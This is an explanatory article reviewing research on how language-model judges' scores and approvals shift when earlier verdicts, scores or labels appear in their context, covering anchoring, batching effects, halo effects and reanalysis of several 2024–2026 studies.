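# How a language-model judge's earlier verdicts affect its later ones

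## What it means for a judge to see its earlier verdicts

A language-model judge is a large language model used to score, approve or reject a piece of work, such as an essay, a refund request, a change to a program or another model's answer. This practice is called LLM-as-a-judge. According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), it spread because human graders are slow and costly, and because the automatic metrics that preceded language models work poorly on open-ended writing. Developers now use judges to rank models, filter training data and supply the reward signal for training new models.

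Judges also review ordinary work. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, does more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (2026). A preview setting, off by default, lets Copilot's approval count toward the approvals a change needs before it can go into the main code, as a teammate's would.

A language-model judge often has an earlier verdict in its context when it produces the next one, because authors revise and resubmit their work, items arrive in batches, and companies keep records of past decisions. Sometimes the earlier verdict is the judge's own.

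### The judge and its context

In the notation of You and colleagues, the simplest kind of judge is a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item, C is whatever else the caller supplies (criteria, reference answers, examples) and ŷ is the verdict. Together, x and C make up the context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces its answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to a working memory and distinguishes it from the model's training data, which is much larger.

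The function takes no other input. A model that rejected a piece of code this morning has no record of the rejection this afternoon unless someone puts it back into C. OpenAI's documentation describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, a program sends all the previous messages again along with the new one. OpenAI and Anthropic both now offer to store the conversation on their servers so that the programmer doesn't have to resend it, but the old text still goes back into C, and OpenAI bills it as input every time.

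One consequence is that an experimenter can remove the earlier verdicts. A person who has seen a score can't unsee it, but an experimenter can call the same model again with the item and the criteria but no earlier verdicts (a fresh context). This gives the judgment the model would have made without them, which serves as the baseline and can be collected many times.

A verdict that appears in the conversation as the judge's own may be one it never gave. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the earlier messages in Claude's name don't have to come from Claude, and programmers can write them themselves. A pipeline can also show a model its own earlier score as if another reviewer had given it. The reasons behind a verdict may be missing too, since many pipelines pass on only a number or the word "approve".

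### How an earlier verdict gets back in

A judge sees its earlier verdict most directly when work is resubmitted. A draft scores below the pass mark, and the revised version comes back to the judge with its history attached. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, imitate this with a short block of text that gives an attempt number and a prior score. Their scale runs from 0 to 5, and a score of 4.0 passes. Every prior score in their experiment is below 4.0 because only failed work is resubmitted in this kind of pipeline. They drew the prior scores at random and left the answer text unchanged, so the scores carried no information about the answer.

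In batching, the earlier verdicts concern other items. Running many items through one conversation saves tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, and Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tests how this affects the verdict on the last item. In the code-review version, the model judges whether a piece of code is production-ready. The test item follows five to fifty other question-and-answer pairs, and in the lopsided versions nine in ten of those pairs have the same answer. On the face of it, rejecting ten other pieces of code has no bearing on whether the eleventh is production-ready.

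A judge may also see stored decisions. You and colleagues find that some judges carry their whole record forward, some summarize it first, and some search it for a relevant entry, though most keep only a short buffer within a single evaluation. GitHub reports that Copilot's reviewer can store a pattern it flagged in one review and reuse it in later ones. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a refund desk where a lookup tool returns three similar past cases, each with a fact sheet and the recorded decision. Such a case adds both the quality of the old request and the verdict on it to the context, and the two may push the new decision in different directions.

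### Anchoring, assimilation, contrast and commitment

Long before language models, psychologists called this anchoring: people start from a value and adjust away from it, but not far enough. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45 in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

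Anchors can also come from a person's own unfinished work. In the same article, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who read 8 × 7 × 6 × ... × 1 and 512 among those who read the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated from the result.

For models, it is safest to use "anchoring" to mean only that a judgment shifts toward a value in the context, without any claim about what causes the shift. Yao and colleagues say explicitly that they use "anchoring" and "contrast" only to name directions.

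A made-up case shows how these ideas differ. A judge scores code changes from 0 to 5 and approves those that score 4.0 or higher. One change adds a file-upload feature, and its code is tidy but has few tests. In a fresh context its score averages 3.9, and the judge approves it on some runs and rejects it on others, so it is a borderline item.

| Idea | What else the context holds | Prediction for the upload feature |
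|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A prior score of 2.0 for this same change, whoever gave it | Below 3.9; with a prior score of 4.8, above |
| Assimilation | Ten other changes, nine of them with a rejection | Fewer approvals; after nine approvals, more |
| Contrast | Ten other changes full of security holes, with no verdicts | A higher score; next to ten excellent changes, a lower one |
| Commitment | A prior score of 2.0, marked once as the judge's own and once as a colleague's | A lower score when the 2.0 is marked as its own |

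Assimilation is broader than anchoring. It covers any shift toward the earlier verdicts, and a run of yes-or-no answers can cause it even without a number to serve as an anchor. Contrast is a shift away from the earlier verdicts or from the quality of the earlier items.

In real use, assimilation and contrast tend to occur together. Ten bad changes will usually come with ten rejections, so the rejections push the judge toward rejecting the upload feature, while the bad changes make it look better by comparison. An experimenter measures the net effect, and a shift near zero could mean that neither effect occurred or that two sizeable effects cancelled out. Yao and colleagues vary the facts and the recorded decisions separately for roughly this reason.

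Commitment is a pull toward an earlier verdict *because the judge gave it*, beyond the pull from having seen it. Measuring it requires comparing the judge's response to its own verdict with its response to the same verdict attributed to someone else. (Studies of managers who must assess people they once hired or promoted look for the same effect in humans.) A baseline in which the judge sees no earlier verdict can't isolate commitment, but it is still needed. The same model tends to give the same answer when it reads the same text, and without a baseline that stability can be mistaken for commitment. For example, a model that gives the upload feature 3.9 on Monday and again on Tuesday, in two fresh contexts, has repeated itself without access to Monday's score.

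### Measuring the shift

The simplest measure is the shift from baseline, which is the average score with the earlier verdict in the context minus the average score in a fresh context. If the upload feature's average falls from 3.9 to 3.6 when the context includes an earlier score of 2.0, the shift is −0.3 points. For approve-or-reject judges, the shift is the difference in approval rates, so a fall from 45% to 20% is a shift of −25 percentage points. Temkit's "bias score" is a similar difference, the share of ten runs that gave a chosen answer after a history minus the share that gave it without one.

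Points on one scale don't compare easily with points on another, and this is where Cohen's d comes in. It divides the shift by the typical spread of the scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues use the standard form,

$$d = \frac{\mu_{1} - \mu_{0}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{1}^2 + \sigma_{0}^2)/2}}$$

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation with the prior score present, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities at baseline. If the upload feature's scores scatter with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both conditions, a shift of −0.3 gives d = −0.5.

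A large d doesn't necessarily mean a large shift in scores. A judge that hardly varies between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would have d = −3 for the same shift, though the two judges' average scores would look the same to anyone using them. Temkit's statistics imply a d that divides the average bias score by the variation of bias scores across models, items and histories, so a d of 0.2 in *AMEL* is not the same quantity as a d of 0.2 in Kapetanovic and colleagues' paper. Neither d nor the raw shift shows whether a decision changed. A drop from 4.1 to 3.9 turns an approval into a rejection, but a larger drop, from 2.5 to 1.5, doesn't change the decision because the score was already a rejection.

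The baseline verdict, made in a fresh context, can be wrong, and an earlier verdict can pull the judge toward the right answer. Calling a shift from the baseline an error therefore requires something more, such as human labels for the items, or an earlier score that the experimenter drew at random, which can't be informative.

### When an earlier verdict deserves weight

Outside the laboratory, earlier verdicts are rarely random. The previous reviewer may have run the tests, for example. A refund desk that approved a request on Tuesday should treat a customer with the same complaint the same way on Thursday, and past decisions help it apply vague rules evenly. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that seeing prior scores can help even human graders with calibration when individual ratings are noisy.

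*Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* (2026), from the software company Atlassian, describes a reviewer that retrieves the code changes and review comments from a similar past task in the same repository. In live use, programmers acted on 41.90% of its comments when it had this material in context, against 31.92% in the control group. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the 875 runs in the test group are those for which the system found a similar past case, and code with a close precedent may be easier to comment on usefully. An offline test on 220 tasks also favored the reviewer with history, but only one of four measures reached statistical significance, and material from other repositories produced no significant gain. The reviewer saw old comments and code, which contain reasons that a new judge can check against the current case, unlike a bare "approved".

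Earlier verdicts also become outdated. GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval when the author pushes new commits, which seems right because the approved code has changed.

If the new verdict is meant to be consistent with earlier ones, the pull toward them is the reason to show them to the judge. But that pull makes the new verdict less useful as a second opinion, and we can estimate the loss with simple arithmetic.

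Suppose two ratings of the same piece of work each miss its true quality by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error of the average rating has a standard deviation of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. If the second rater instead sees the first rating and moves halfway toward it, the second rating's error becomes half the first rater's error plus half the second rater's own. The first rater's error then has a weight of three quarters in the average and the second rater's has a weight of one quarter, so the standard deviation of the average's error rises to 0.5 × √(0.75² + 0.25²), or about 0.40. The errors of the two ratings now correlate at about 0.71.

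The second rater is right to settle halfway between two equally good ratings, and the resulting rating, taken alone, errs by 0.35 instead of 0.5. The problem arises when somebody averages the two ratings or takes their agreement as confirmation, because that counts the first rating again. Copying also makes the ratings agree more often. If the errors follow a bell curve, independent ratings fall within half a point of each other about 52% of the time, and half-copied ones about 84% of the time, even though the average of the half-copied pair is less accurate.

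Tversky and Kahneman noticed the same thing in people. We are more confident predicting the final grades of a student with straight B's than those of a student with a mix of A's and C's. Consistent evidence is often redundant, which makes our predictions less accurate even as we become more confident in them.

A fresh context removes the copying, but two calls to the same model still aren't independent because they share the model's blind spots. If the errors of two fresh calls correlate at 0.5, a guess for illustration, their average has an error of about 0.43. That is worse than the half-copied pair, because the second rater in that pair began with errors unrelated to the first's.

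## Experiments that attach an earlier score or label to the item being judged

The most direct way to test whether an earlier score pulls a later one toward it is to attach different made-up scores to the same piece of work and see whether the new score changes. Kapetanovic and colleagues at the communications company Infobip did this with 20 texts, eight judges and 192,000 calls.

### Twenty answers with a failing score attached

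The team set 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2, which did not serve as a judge, wrote one answer to each. The team wanted answers that would normally score between 3.0 and 5.0, many of which fall close to the pass mark of 4.0. They therefore asked GPT-5.2 for "competent but not exceptional" work and regenerated any answer that was uniformly excellent or poor.

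Every judge scored every answer under three conditions. The baseline prompt contained the task, the answer and the scoring rubric. The second prompt added only a note that the answer was a revision. The third added the same note, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a random prior score between 0 and 3.99. Each judge did this 100 times at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is). Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

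The team calculated confidence intervals by resampling the 20 tasks instead of the calls, because a hundred scores for one text show precisely how a judge treats that text but give little evidence of how it would treat another. The table shows how each judge's scores and acceptance rate differed from baseline when the prompt included the full block with the prior score.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
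|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

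Seven of the eight judges scored the same text lower when it came with a failing score. Llama-3.1-8B showed no effect, and its apparent gain in acceptance is within the noise. Claude's average score fell the most, but its wide interval means the size of the drop depended heavily on the text. GPT-4.1's drop varied less between texts. A drop of 0.41 would move an answer with a baseline of 4.2 a little under a fifth of the way to the average prior score, which was about 2.0.

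The two measures of harm rank the models differently. DeepSeek-R1's average fell almost four times as far as Gemma's, yet Gemma's acceptance rate fell further, presumably because more of its scores sat just above 4.0. Cohen's d gives a third ranking, with Llama-3.2-3B first at −0.71, ahead of Claude at −0.44, because Llama-3.2-3B's scores vary much less. Model size doesn't predict the effect, at least within the Llama family, where the smallest model's scores shifted and those of the two larger models barely did.

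Some of the fall could come from the scale's upper limit, since an answer that already scores 5.0 can't score higher. To check this, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 pairings of judge and task with a baseline average of at least 3.0 and below 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points, so the upper limit can't explain the whole fall.

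The average shift was much smaller for code review (−0.05 points) than for creative writing (−0.28), summarization (−0.32) or factual questions (−0.34). This is too little evidence to conclude that judges of code are unaffected. The category has only five texts, and the judges graded written answers to code-review tasks, using a rubric adapted from one for summaries, rather than deciding whether a change to a program should be accepted. Experiments on code itself, described below, found large effects.

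### Whether the size of the earlier score matters

If judges anchor the way people do, a prior score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than a prior score of 3.9 would.

To test this, the team examined the probabilities behind GPT-4.1's scores. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it produces one, and OpenAI's interface can return those probabilities. The team chose one creative-writing task where the effect was strong and set the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose the most likely token nearly every time. They made 100 calls at baseline, 100 with the revision note, and 100 with each of four prior scores (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9).

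The average score was 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with a prior score. The probability that the model would write "5" as the first digit of the score dropped from 0.93 to almost zero, and the probability of a "4" rose from 0.07 to almost one. The four prior scores had practically the same effect, with each extra point changing the probability of a "4" by 0.0002.

This differs from classic anchoring, as in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment, where people gave higher estimates after seeing a high number than after seeing a low one. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found the classic pattern in GPT-4 and related models, which on many questions gave higher answers after a high hint than after a low one. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that numerical anchors also shift the probabilities models assign to possible answers, by amounts that vary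 between models.

GPT-4.1's response may be flat because all four prior scores are below the pass mark of 4.0. Both 1.0 and 3.9 mean that the last attempt failed, and the judge may be responding to that failure. Or any extra block of metadata containing a number might have had the same effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test an irrelevant number, and they say that their data can't separate these explanations. The revision note, which contains no score, accounts for 0.20 of the 0.64-point fall.

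The flat response may also be peculiar to that one text. The same paper reports a second GPT-4.1 experiment, on a summarization task, which tested a warning to ignore the metadata and a step-by-step prompt as remedies. Neither reduced the overall shift in that experiment. With the ordinary prompt, the average score was 4.25 at baseline and 3.82 with a prior score in view. But here the new score rose by 0.27 for every extra point of prior score. A straight line with that slope puts the new score at about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and about 4.2, close to baseline, after a prior score of 3.9. This is ordinary anchoring, and it is not much weaker than in Tversky and Kahneman's human subjects, whose estimates moved by 20 points for a 55-point difference on the wheel, or 0.36 per point.

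The first-digit measure is also coarse, since it can't distinguish a 4.2 from a 4.5. The probes of other models are inconclusive too. Of three Llama models that the team tested on the creative-writing task, only the smallest lowered its score noticeably, by 0.12 points, so there was hardly any shift to explain in the other two.

A related experiment also found that the value of the attached score matters. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, showed judges a reference answer to the same question with a score attached. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the answer they were judging a similar score. However, the team had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write each reference answer to fit its score, so the answers differed in quality and the judges could have been reacting to the text as well as the number.

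The claim that a prior score affects a judge's verdict merely by being present rests on evidence from one model and one text. It may hold for some items and not others.

### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. Humans had labelled each item compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, built on Llama-3-8B, had got 219 right and 222 wrong.

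On a second look at the 222 items that were first labeled wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 in a fresh context but only 25 when it could see the old label. With a revision note that left out the label, it corrected 51, about as many as in a fresh context, so presenting the task as a revision doesn't explain the drop in this task.

When GPT-4.1 could see the wrong label that another model had given earlier, it repeated that label for 181 of the 222 items. It gave the same label to 146 of them without seeing it, because the two models made many of the same mistakes. Seeing the label therefore added 35 repetitions, and attributing all 181 to the label would overstate its effect about fivefold.

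For the 219 items that the old classifier had got right, the team picked a wrong label at random and presented it as the earlier one. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of these items correctly at baseline. When shown the false label, it switched to that label on 17 of the 167, or about 10% (95% interval 6% to 15%). Its accuracy on all 219 fell from 76% to 68%.

Both tests used only wrong labels, so we can't tell whether the company would do better to hide the old classifier's labels or show them. At baseline, GPT-4.1 was right on 48 of the 222 items the classifier got wrong and 167 of the 219 it got right. That is 215 of 441, or 49%, about the same accuracy as the classifier it was checking. If GPT-4.1 saw the real labels, it would lose about 23 of its corrections, but it might also get right some of the 52 items that it got wrong on its own and the classifier got right. If it gained more than 23 of those,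 total accuracy would go up, though GPT-4.1 would still be worse at its job of catching the classifier's mistakes.

### Approvals and high scores

Kapetanovic and colleagues used only failing scores, so their score experiment doesn't test whether an earlier approval makes a judge lenient. The compliance data must contain some errors in the lenient direction, such as a prohibited message labeled "compliant", but the paper doesn't report them separately.

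The score experiment has two other limits. The prompt always included an attempt number with the prior score, and a judge might mark a text down because its author is on a fourth try. The prompt also didn't identify who had given the score, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a judge's commitment to its own earlier verdict.

The closest evidence on high scores comes from Preiss and Yang's *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026). They had Llama and Falcon models grade 98 health research papers from 1 to 4, the scale of the UK's national research assessment, and showed them each paper with every possible score in turn. They attributed the score to a specialized model, SciBERT, and told the models to depart from it only on substantial evidence, which amounts to an instruction to anchor.

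Even so, the supplied score had only a modest effect on the final one. The two matched 32% of the time. A judge that ignored the supplied score would have matched it 25% of the time, because each of the four values came up equally often. The correlation between the two scores was 0.32.

Preiss and Yang also supplied the score that human reviewers had given the paper. In their main setting, with Llama-3.1-8B, supplying this score corrected 31 of 68 scores that had been too low and 38 of 82 that had been too high, so a supplied score seems able to raise a grade about as easily as lower it. The written reviews changed along with the scores. When a low score rose to match the human one, more of the new review's sentences were typically about strengths and fewer about weaknesses. This makes anchoring harder to catch by checking whether a judge's reasons support its score.

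Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, had eight models approve or reject C and C++ functions, half of which had a real security flaw. The models saw each function in two versions, one with a sentence stating that an automated security analysis had marked the code SAFE and one with a sentence stating that it had marked the code VULNERABLE.

Llama 3.3 flagged 41 percentage points more of the flawed functions after the VULNERABLE label than after the SAFE label. The difference was 28 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures compare the two labels with each other, not with a baseline, so they combine any leniency after SAFE with any harshness after VULNERABLE. The labels didn't make the models better at telling flawed functions from harmless ones. Claude's false alarms on harmless functions rose by 32 points, slightly more than its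 correct detections.

In contrast, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Small 3 each flagged about 9 points more of the flawed functions after the SAFE label, and GPT-5.2 did much the same on Java and Python code. The bare claim of safety may have prompted a closer look. Shahriar and colleagues also tried a softer wording, in which the code had passed or not passed its "pre-merge security checks". With that wording, GPT-5.2's reversal nearly disappeared, Mistral's verdicts shifted toward the label by 22 points, and Claude's shift fell from 28 points to 10. Because rewording one sentence can reverse the effect, these results are a poor basis for predicting how a particular pipeline will behave.

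Nobody appears to have repeated any of these experiments on models released since mid-2026. The newest judge in Kapetanovic and colleagues' study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from 2025. The nearest test on recent models, *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), is on a slightly different subject. Liu and Gao showed models notes from a code-analysis tool about particular operations in a function, and some of the notes were false. A false assurance described a check that wasn't there, for example that line 12 checks a value before the program uses it. A false alarm described an existing check as missing.

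Liu and Gao developed their measure on four model configurations, then fixed their prediction before testing seven new models, including Kimi K3, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They predicted correctly that false assurances would shift verdicts more than false alarms would. The average difference was 16 percentage points, with each kind of false note compared against true notes about the same operations. False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by 13 to 19 points in four of the seven models.

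False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it. DeepSeek's chat model correctly cleared 67% of repaired functions when given true notes and 79% when given false alarms. With a false alarm, the model looked at the right line and found the supposedly missing check.

If earlier verdicts work like these notes, a mistaken approval could do more damage than a mistaken rejection, and the effect of the failing scores in the 20-text experiment would understate the problem. But the analogy is loose, because a judge can check a note about line 12 against that line, while a prior score of 2.0 doesn't point to anything in the text. That may be why the prior score pulled scores down when false alarms about code mostly didn't.

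### Several scores in one answer

An earlier score can also come from within the same response from the judge. Developers often ask a judge to rate several qualities at once because it is cheaper, so the first rating is already in the context when the model writes the second. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) was an early paper to describe this as anchoring.

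In one experiment, GPT-4 rated news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance, in that order, in a single answer. Its coherence and consistency ratings correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human ratings of the same summaries. A coherent summary can still get the facts wrong, but GPT-4's ratings barely separated the two qualities.

This doesn't prove that the first rating influenced the second. GPT-4 might have formed one general impression of each summary and reported it four times, which psychologists call a halo effect. The ratings would then agree just as well if it gave them in separate calls. In a second experiment, Stureborg and colleagues tested the effect of order more directly by moving coherence from first place to second, third and fourth in GPT-3.5's answer. The rank correlation between the model's coherence ratings and those of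 experts went from 0.400 to 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368. The decline is small and not quite steady, but it is in the direction expected from anchoring. The researchers recommended asking the model to rate one quality per call.

Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had judges score Brazilian school essays on five competencies, either all in one answer or with a separate call for each. It measures halo as the correlation that remains between a judge's scores after a statistical model has accounted for the essay's overall quality and the judge's strictness. The median across six inexpensive judges was 0.31 with all five scores in one answer and 0.16 with separate calls, and halo fell for five of the six judges. Roughly half of the halo therefore came from producing the scores together, and the rest remained when the judge had no earlier score to see.

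Human raters also show a halo effect, possibly a stronger one than language-model judges do. When Sunkavalli compared judges with two trained human raters on the same English essays and scoring traits, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible human. He considers the question open because an earlier comparison across different essays suggested the opposite.

Asking a judge to keep the criteria apart does not reliably replace judging each one in a separate call. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, includes an instruction in its joint-judgment prompt not to let one criterion influence another. Judges were still more likely to prefer the same response on every criterion when they judged all the criteria in one pass than when they judged each separately.

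However, separate calls don't necessarily make the scores more accurate. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared joint and separate calls for twelve judges, using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each possible verdict equal weight. Separate calls lowered the average by only 0.2 points when the judges gave just verdicts, but by 3.0 points when they also had to give reasons. Asking for reasons raised macro-F1 in joint calls and lowered it in separate ones. In a joint call, a judge's explanation of why a response is untruthful may help it assess safety, but a separate call doesn't include that explanation.

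## Experiments that place a run of earlier verdicts before a new item

Temkit's *AMEL* is the largest experiment on batching, where the earlier verdicts concern other items. It leaves little doubt that a run of earlier verdicts changes later ones. Temkit concludes that models conform to the run, but the paper's own numbers indicate the opposite.

Temkit used three yes/no tasks: whether a piece of code is production-ready, whether a comment is appropriate, and whether a meal is a healthy choice. Each task had 21 test items, a third of them clearly good, a third clearly bad and a third ambiguous. A model judged every item ten times in a fresh context and ten times after each of twelve histories. The histories contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 question-and-answer pairs about other items, with answers that were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit supplied these answers instead of using the models'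 own verdicts. The answers were correct, so bad code got a "no" and good code a "yes".

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, covered 11 models and 75,898 calls. A revision added DeepSeek V4 Flash, for a total of 12 models and 84,088 calls. The figures below come from the revision.

For each combination of model, item and history, Temkit compared the model's most common answer after the history with its most common answer in a fresh context. The two differed in 15.3% of cases (29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals). Some of these differences are due to chance, because a model that gives mixed answers on an item can approve it six times in one set of ten runs and four times in the next. But in a fresh context the models gave mixed answers in only about one case in eight, so chance can't account for the whole 15.3%.

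### Which way the answers moved

Temkit reports an overall effect of d = −0.17 and reads it as conformity, with earlier rejections pulling harder than earlier approvals. Both claims depend on what a negative score means. The formula is

$$BS = P(r^{*} \mid \text{history}) - P(r^{*} \mid \text{fresh context})$$

where r* is the majority answer in the history.

Suppose a judge rejects the upload feature from the earlier example in 55 of 100 fresh runs. If it conforms to a mostly-"no" history and rejects the feature in 66 of 100 runs, the score is 0.66 − 0.55 = +0.11. If it rejects the feature in only 44 of 100 runs after that history, the score is −0.11. Conformity should give a positive score after either a mostly-"no" or a mostly-"yes" history.

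The average score after mostly-"no" histories was −0.113, which by the formula means "no" became about 11 points less common. In the main text, Temkit describes the same figure as 11 points *more* "no", as if the score always measured "yes".

| History | Reported score | Change in "yes" answers, as the main text reads it | Change in "yes" answers, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.113 | −11.3 points | +11.3 points |
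| Evenly split | −0.101 | −10.1 points | Undefined, as there is no majority answer |
| 90% "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points | +5.3 points |

Under the main text's interpretation, "yes" is 16.6 points more common after approvals than after rejections, which would be clear assimilation, but the formula implies that "yes" is 6 points less common after approvals.

An appendix to the revision shows which reading is right. It lists five comments on which GPT-4.1 Nano's verdict changed completely, including "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" In a fresh context, Nano called this comment inappropriate ten times out of ten. After ten mostly-"no" pairs, it called the comment appropriate ten times out of ten, for a score of −1.00. A negative score after a mostly-"no" history therefore means fewer rejections. Temkit explains the examples this way in the appendix but keeps the opposite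 reading in the main results.

The probabilities behind the answers support the same conclusion. On the 21 code items, the average probability that Nano would begin its answer with "Yes" was 0.13 in a fresh context, and it rose after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probability started at 0.14 and also rose after both. If earlier rejections pulled a model toward rejection, the mostly-"no" histories should have lowered that probability. This is weaker evidence than the five comments, though, because a model that has just read a string of yes-or-no answers may copy the format, which could make both "Yes" and "No" more likely as a first word.

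"Yes" answers rose by about 11 points after mostly-"no" histories and by about 5 after mostly-"yes" ones. Most of this change is a rise in approval that followed both kinds of history, averaging 8 points, so the results show neither conformity nor simple contrast. The 6-point gap between the two histories is in the direction of contrast, but it comes from 63 test items and is small enough that another set of items might not reproduce it.

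Even if the gap is real, it may come from the earlier items rather than the verdicts on them, because the rejected items in Temkit's accurate histories were bad ones. Yao and colleagues found that past cases and their recorded decisions have opposite effects on a new decision.

### Claims that depend on the sign

Temkit's public code repository, which describes an earlier stage of the analysis, summarizes the result as "assimilation, not contrast". The revised paper instead reports that models conform when the history's majority answer is also correct for the new item (an average score of +0.055) and resist when it is not (−0.116). But a model that only resisted the history would score zero, so the negative score means that the models moved away from it.

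The general rise in "yes" answers explains both parts of this pattern. Temkit coded the ambiguous items as "yes", so "yes" counts as the correct answer for two thirds of the items. For those items, a positive score after a mostly-"yes" history and a negative score after a mostly-"no" history both mean that the judge approved more often. Results for the clearly bad items hardly changed.

The claim about rejections is no better supported. Ignoring the sign, the average change was 0.169 after mostly-"no" histories and 0.111 after mostly-"yes" ones, a ratio of 1.52. This difference in size holds whichever reading is correct. But if a run of rejections leads to fewer rejections, there is no extra pull toward "no", and so no need to explain one by, for example, a bias toward caution from training.

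Temkit looked for such an explanation by reversing the code question to "Should this code be rejected?", so that "yes" meant rejection. The ratio fell from 1.41 to 1.12 for Nano and from 1.11 to 0.98 for Llama. None of these differences was statistically significant, with 21 items per model.

The ranking of models is also doubtful. Temkit reports d = −0.34 for Nano, −0.22 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and −0.17 for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and concludes that larger models are usually less biased. Each of these figures averages over all three kinds of history. A model that scored +0.10 after mostly-"yes" histories and −0.10 after mostly-"no" ones would average zero, although both histories had changed its answers by ten points. A d close to zero may therefore come from a steady judge or from one whose shifts cancel out. Temkit also calls Qwen3 4B "contrarian" because its score was positive,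 but under the formula a positive score means a shift toward the majority answer.

### Histories with no majority

Evenly split histories contain no majority verdict for the judge to follow or react against, yet the average score after them is −0.101, almost as large in magnitude as the score after mostly-"no" histories.

The formula doesn't specify whether this score measures the change in "yes" or "no" verdicts, but the code-review results make "no" much more likely. After 50 evenly split pairs, Llama's score on the code items was −0.45. If the score measured "yes" verdicts, approvals would have fallen by 45 points, but Llama's first-word probability suggests that it approved only about 14% of the time to begin with. The score probably measures "no" verdicts, which would mean that balanced histories raised approval by about 10 points on average, between the increases for mostly-"no" histories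 (11) and mostly-"yes" ones (5).

Temkit replaced the 50 earlier judgments with 50 trivia questions and answers, such as the capital of France, to test whether any conversation would have the same effect. The table shows the scores on the same code items.

| Model | After 50 evenly split judgments | After 50 trivia answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.18 |

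Nano's shift after trivia was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while Llama's was not. For these two models, some of the effect may come from having any conversation in the context, but most of it requires earlier judgments. The comparison supports the conclusion that the presence of earlier judgments matters, whichever way they went. Temkit infers instead that the effect depends mostly on the polarity of the history, meaning which answer prevails in it, but that can't be right for an evenly split history, which has no polarity.

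Nobody has tested why earlier judgments would make these models more lenient. One possibility is that the models are too strict when the context contains no earlier judgments. Seven of the 21 code items were written to be clearly acceptable, but Nano's average probability of opening with "Yes" was only 0.13. A history that includes some approved code might indicate that "production-ready" is a lower bar than the model was applying. Some of the shift would then be a correction, though this wouldn't explain why approval rose least after the histories with the most approvals.

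All these effect sizes are somewhat uncertain because some responses were too hedged to count as "yes" or "no". This happened more often in a fresh context (9.7%) than after a mostly-"no" history (6.3%). Temkit recalculated the overall effect under the two most extreme assumptions about what the hedged answers would have been, and d ranged from −0.025 to −0.32.

### Five earlier verdicts or fifty

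On average, longer runs of verdicts did not have a larger effect. In the fitted trend, the score changes by only 0.002 between 5 and 50 turns. The shift was already present at five turns, the shortest history in the experiment, so one or two turns may be enough to produce it.

The average combines models that behaved somewhat differently. Between 5 and 50 turns, Llama's probability of opening with "Yes" on the code items rose by a further 0.04 with mostly-"no" histories and 0.13 with mostly-"yes" ones. Nano's probability changed less, and the changes were of borderline statistical significance.

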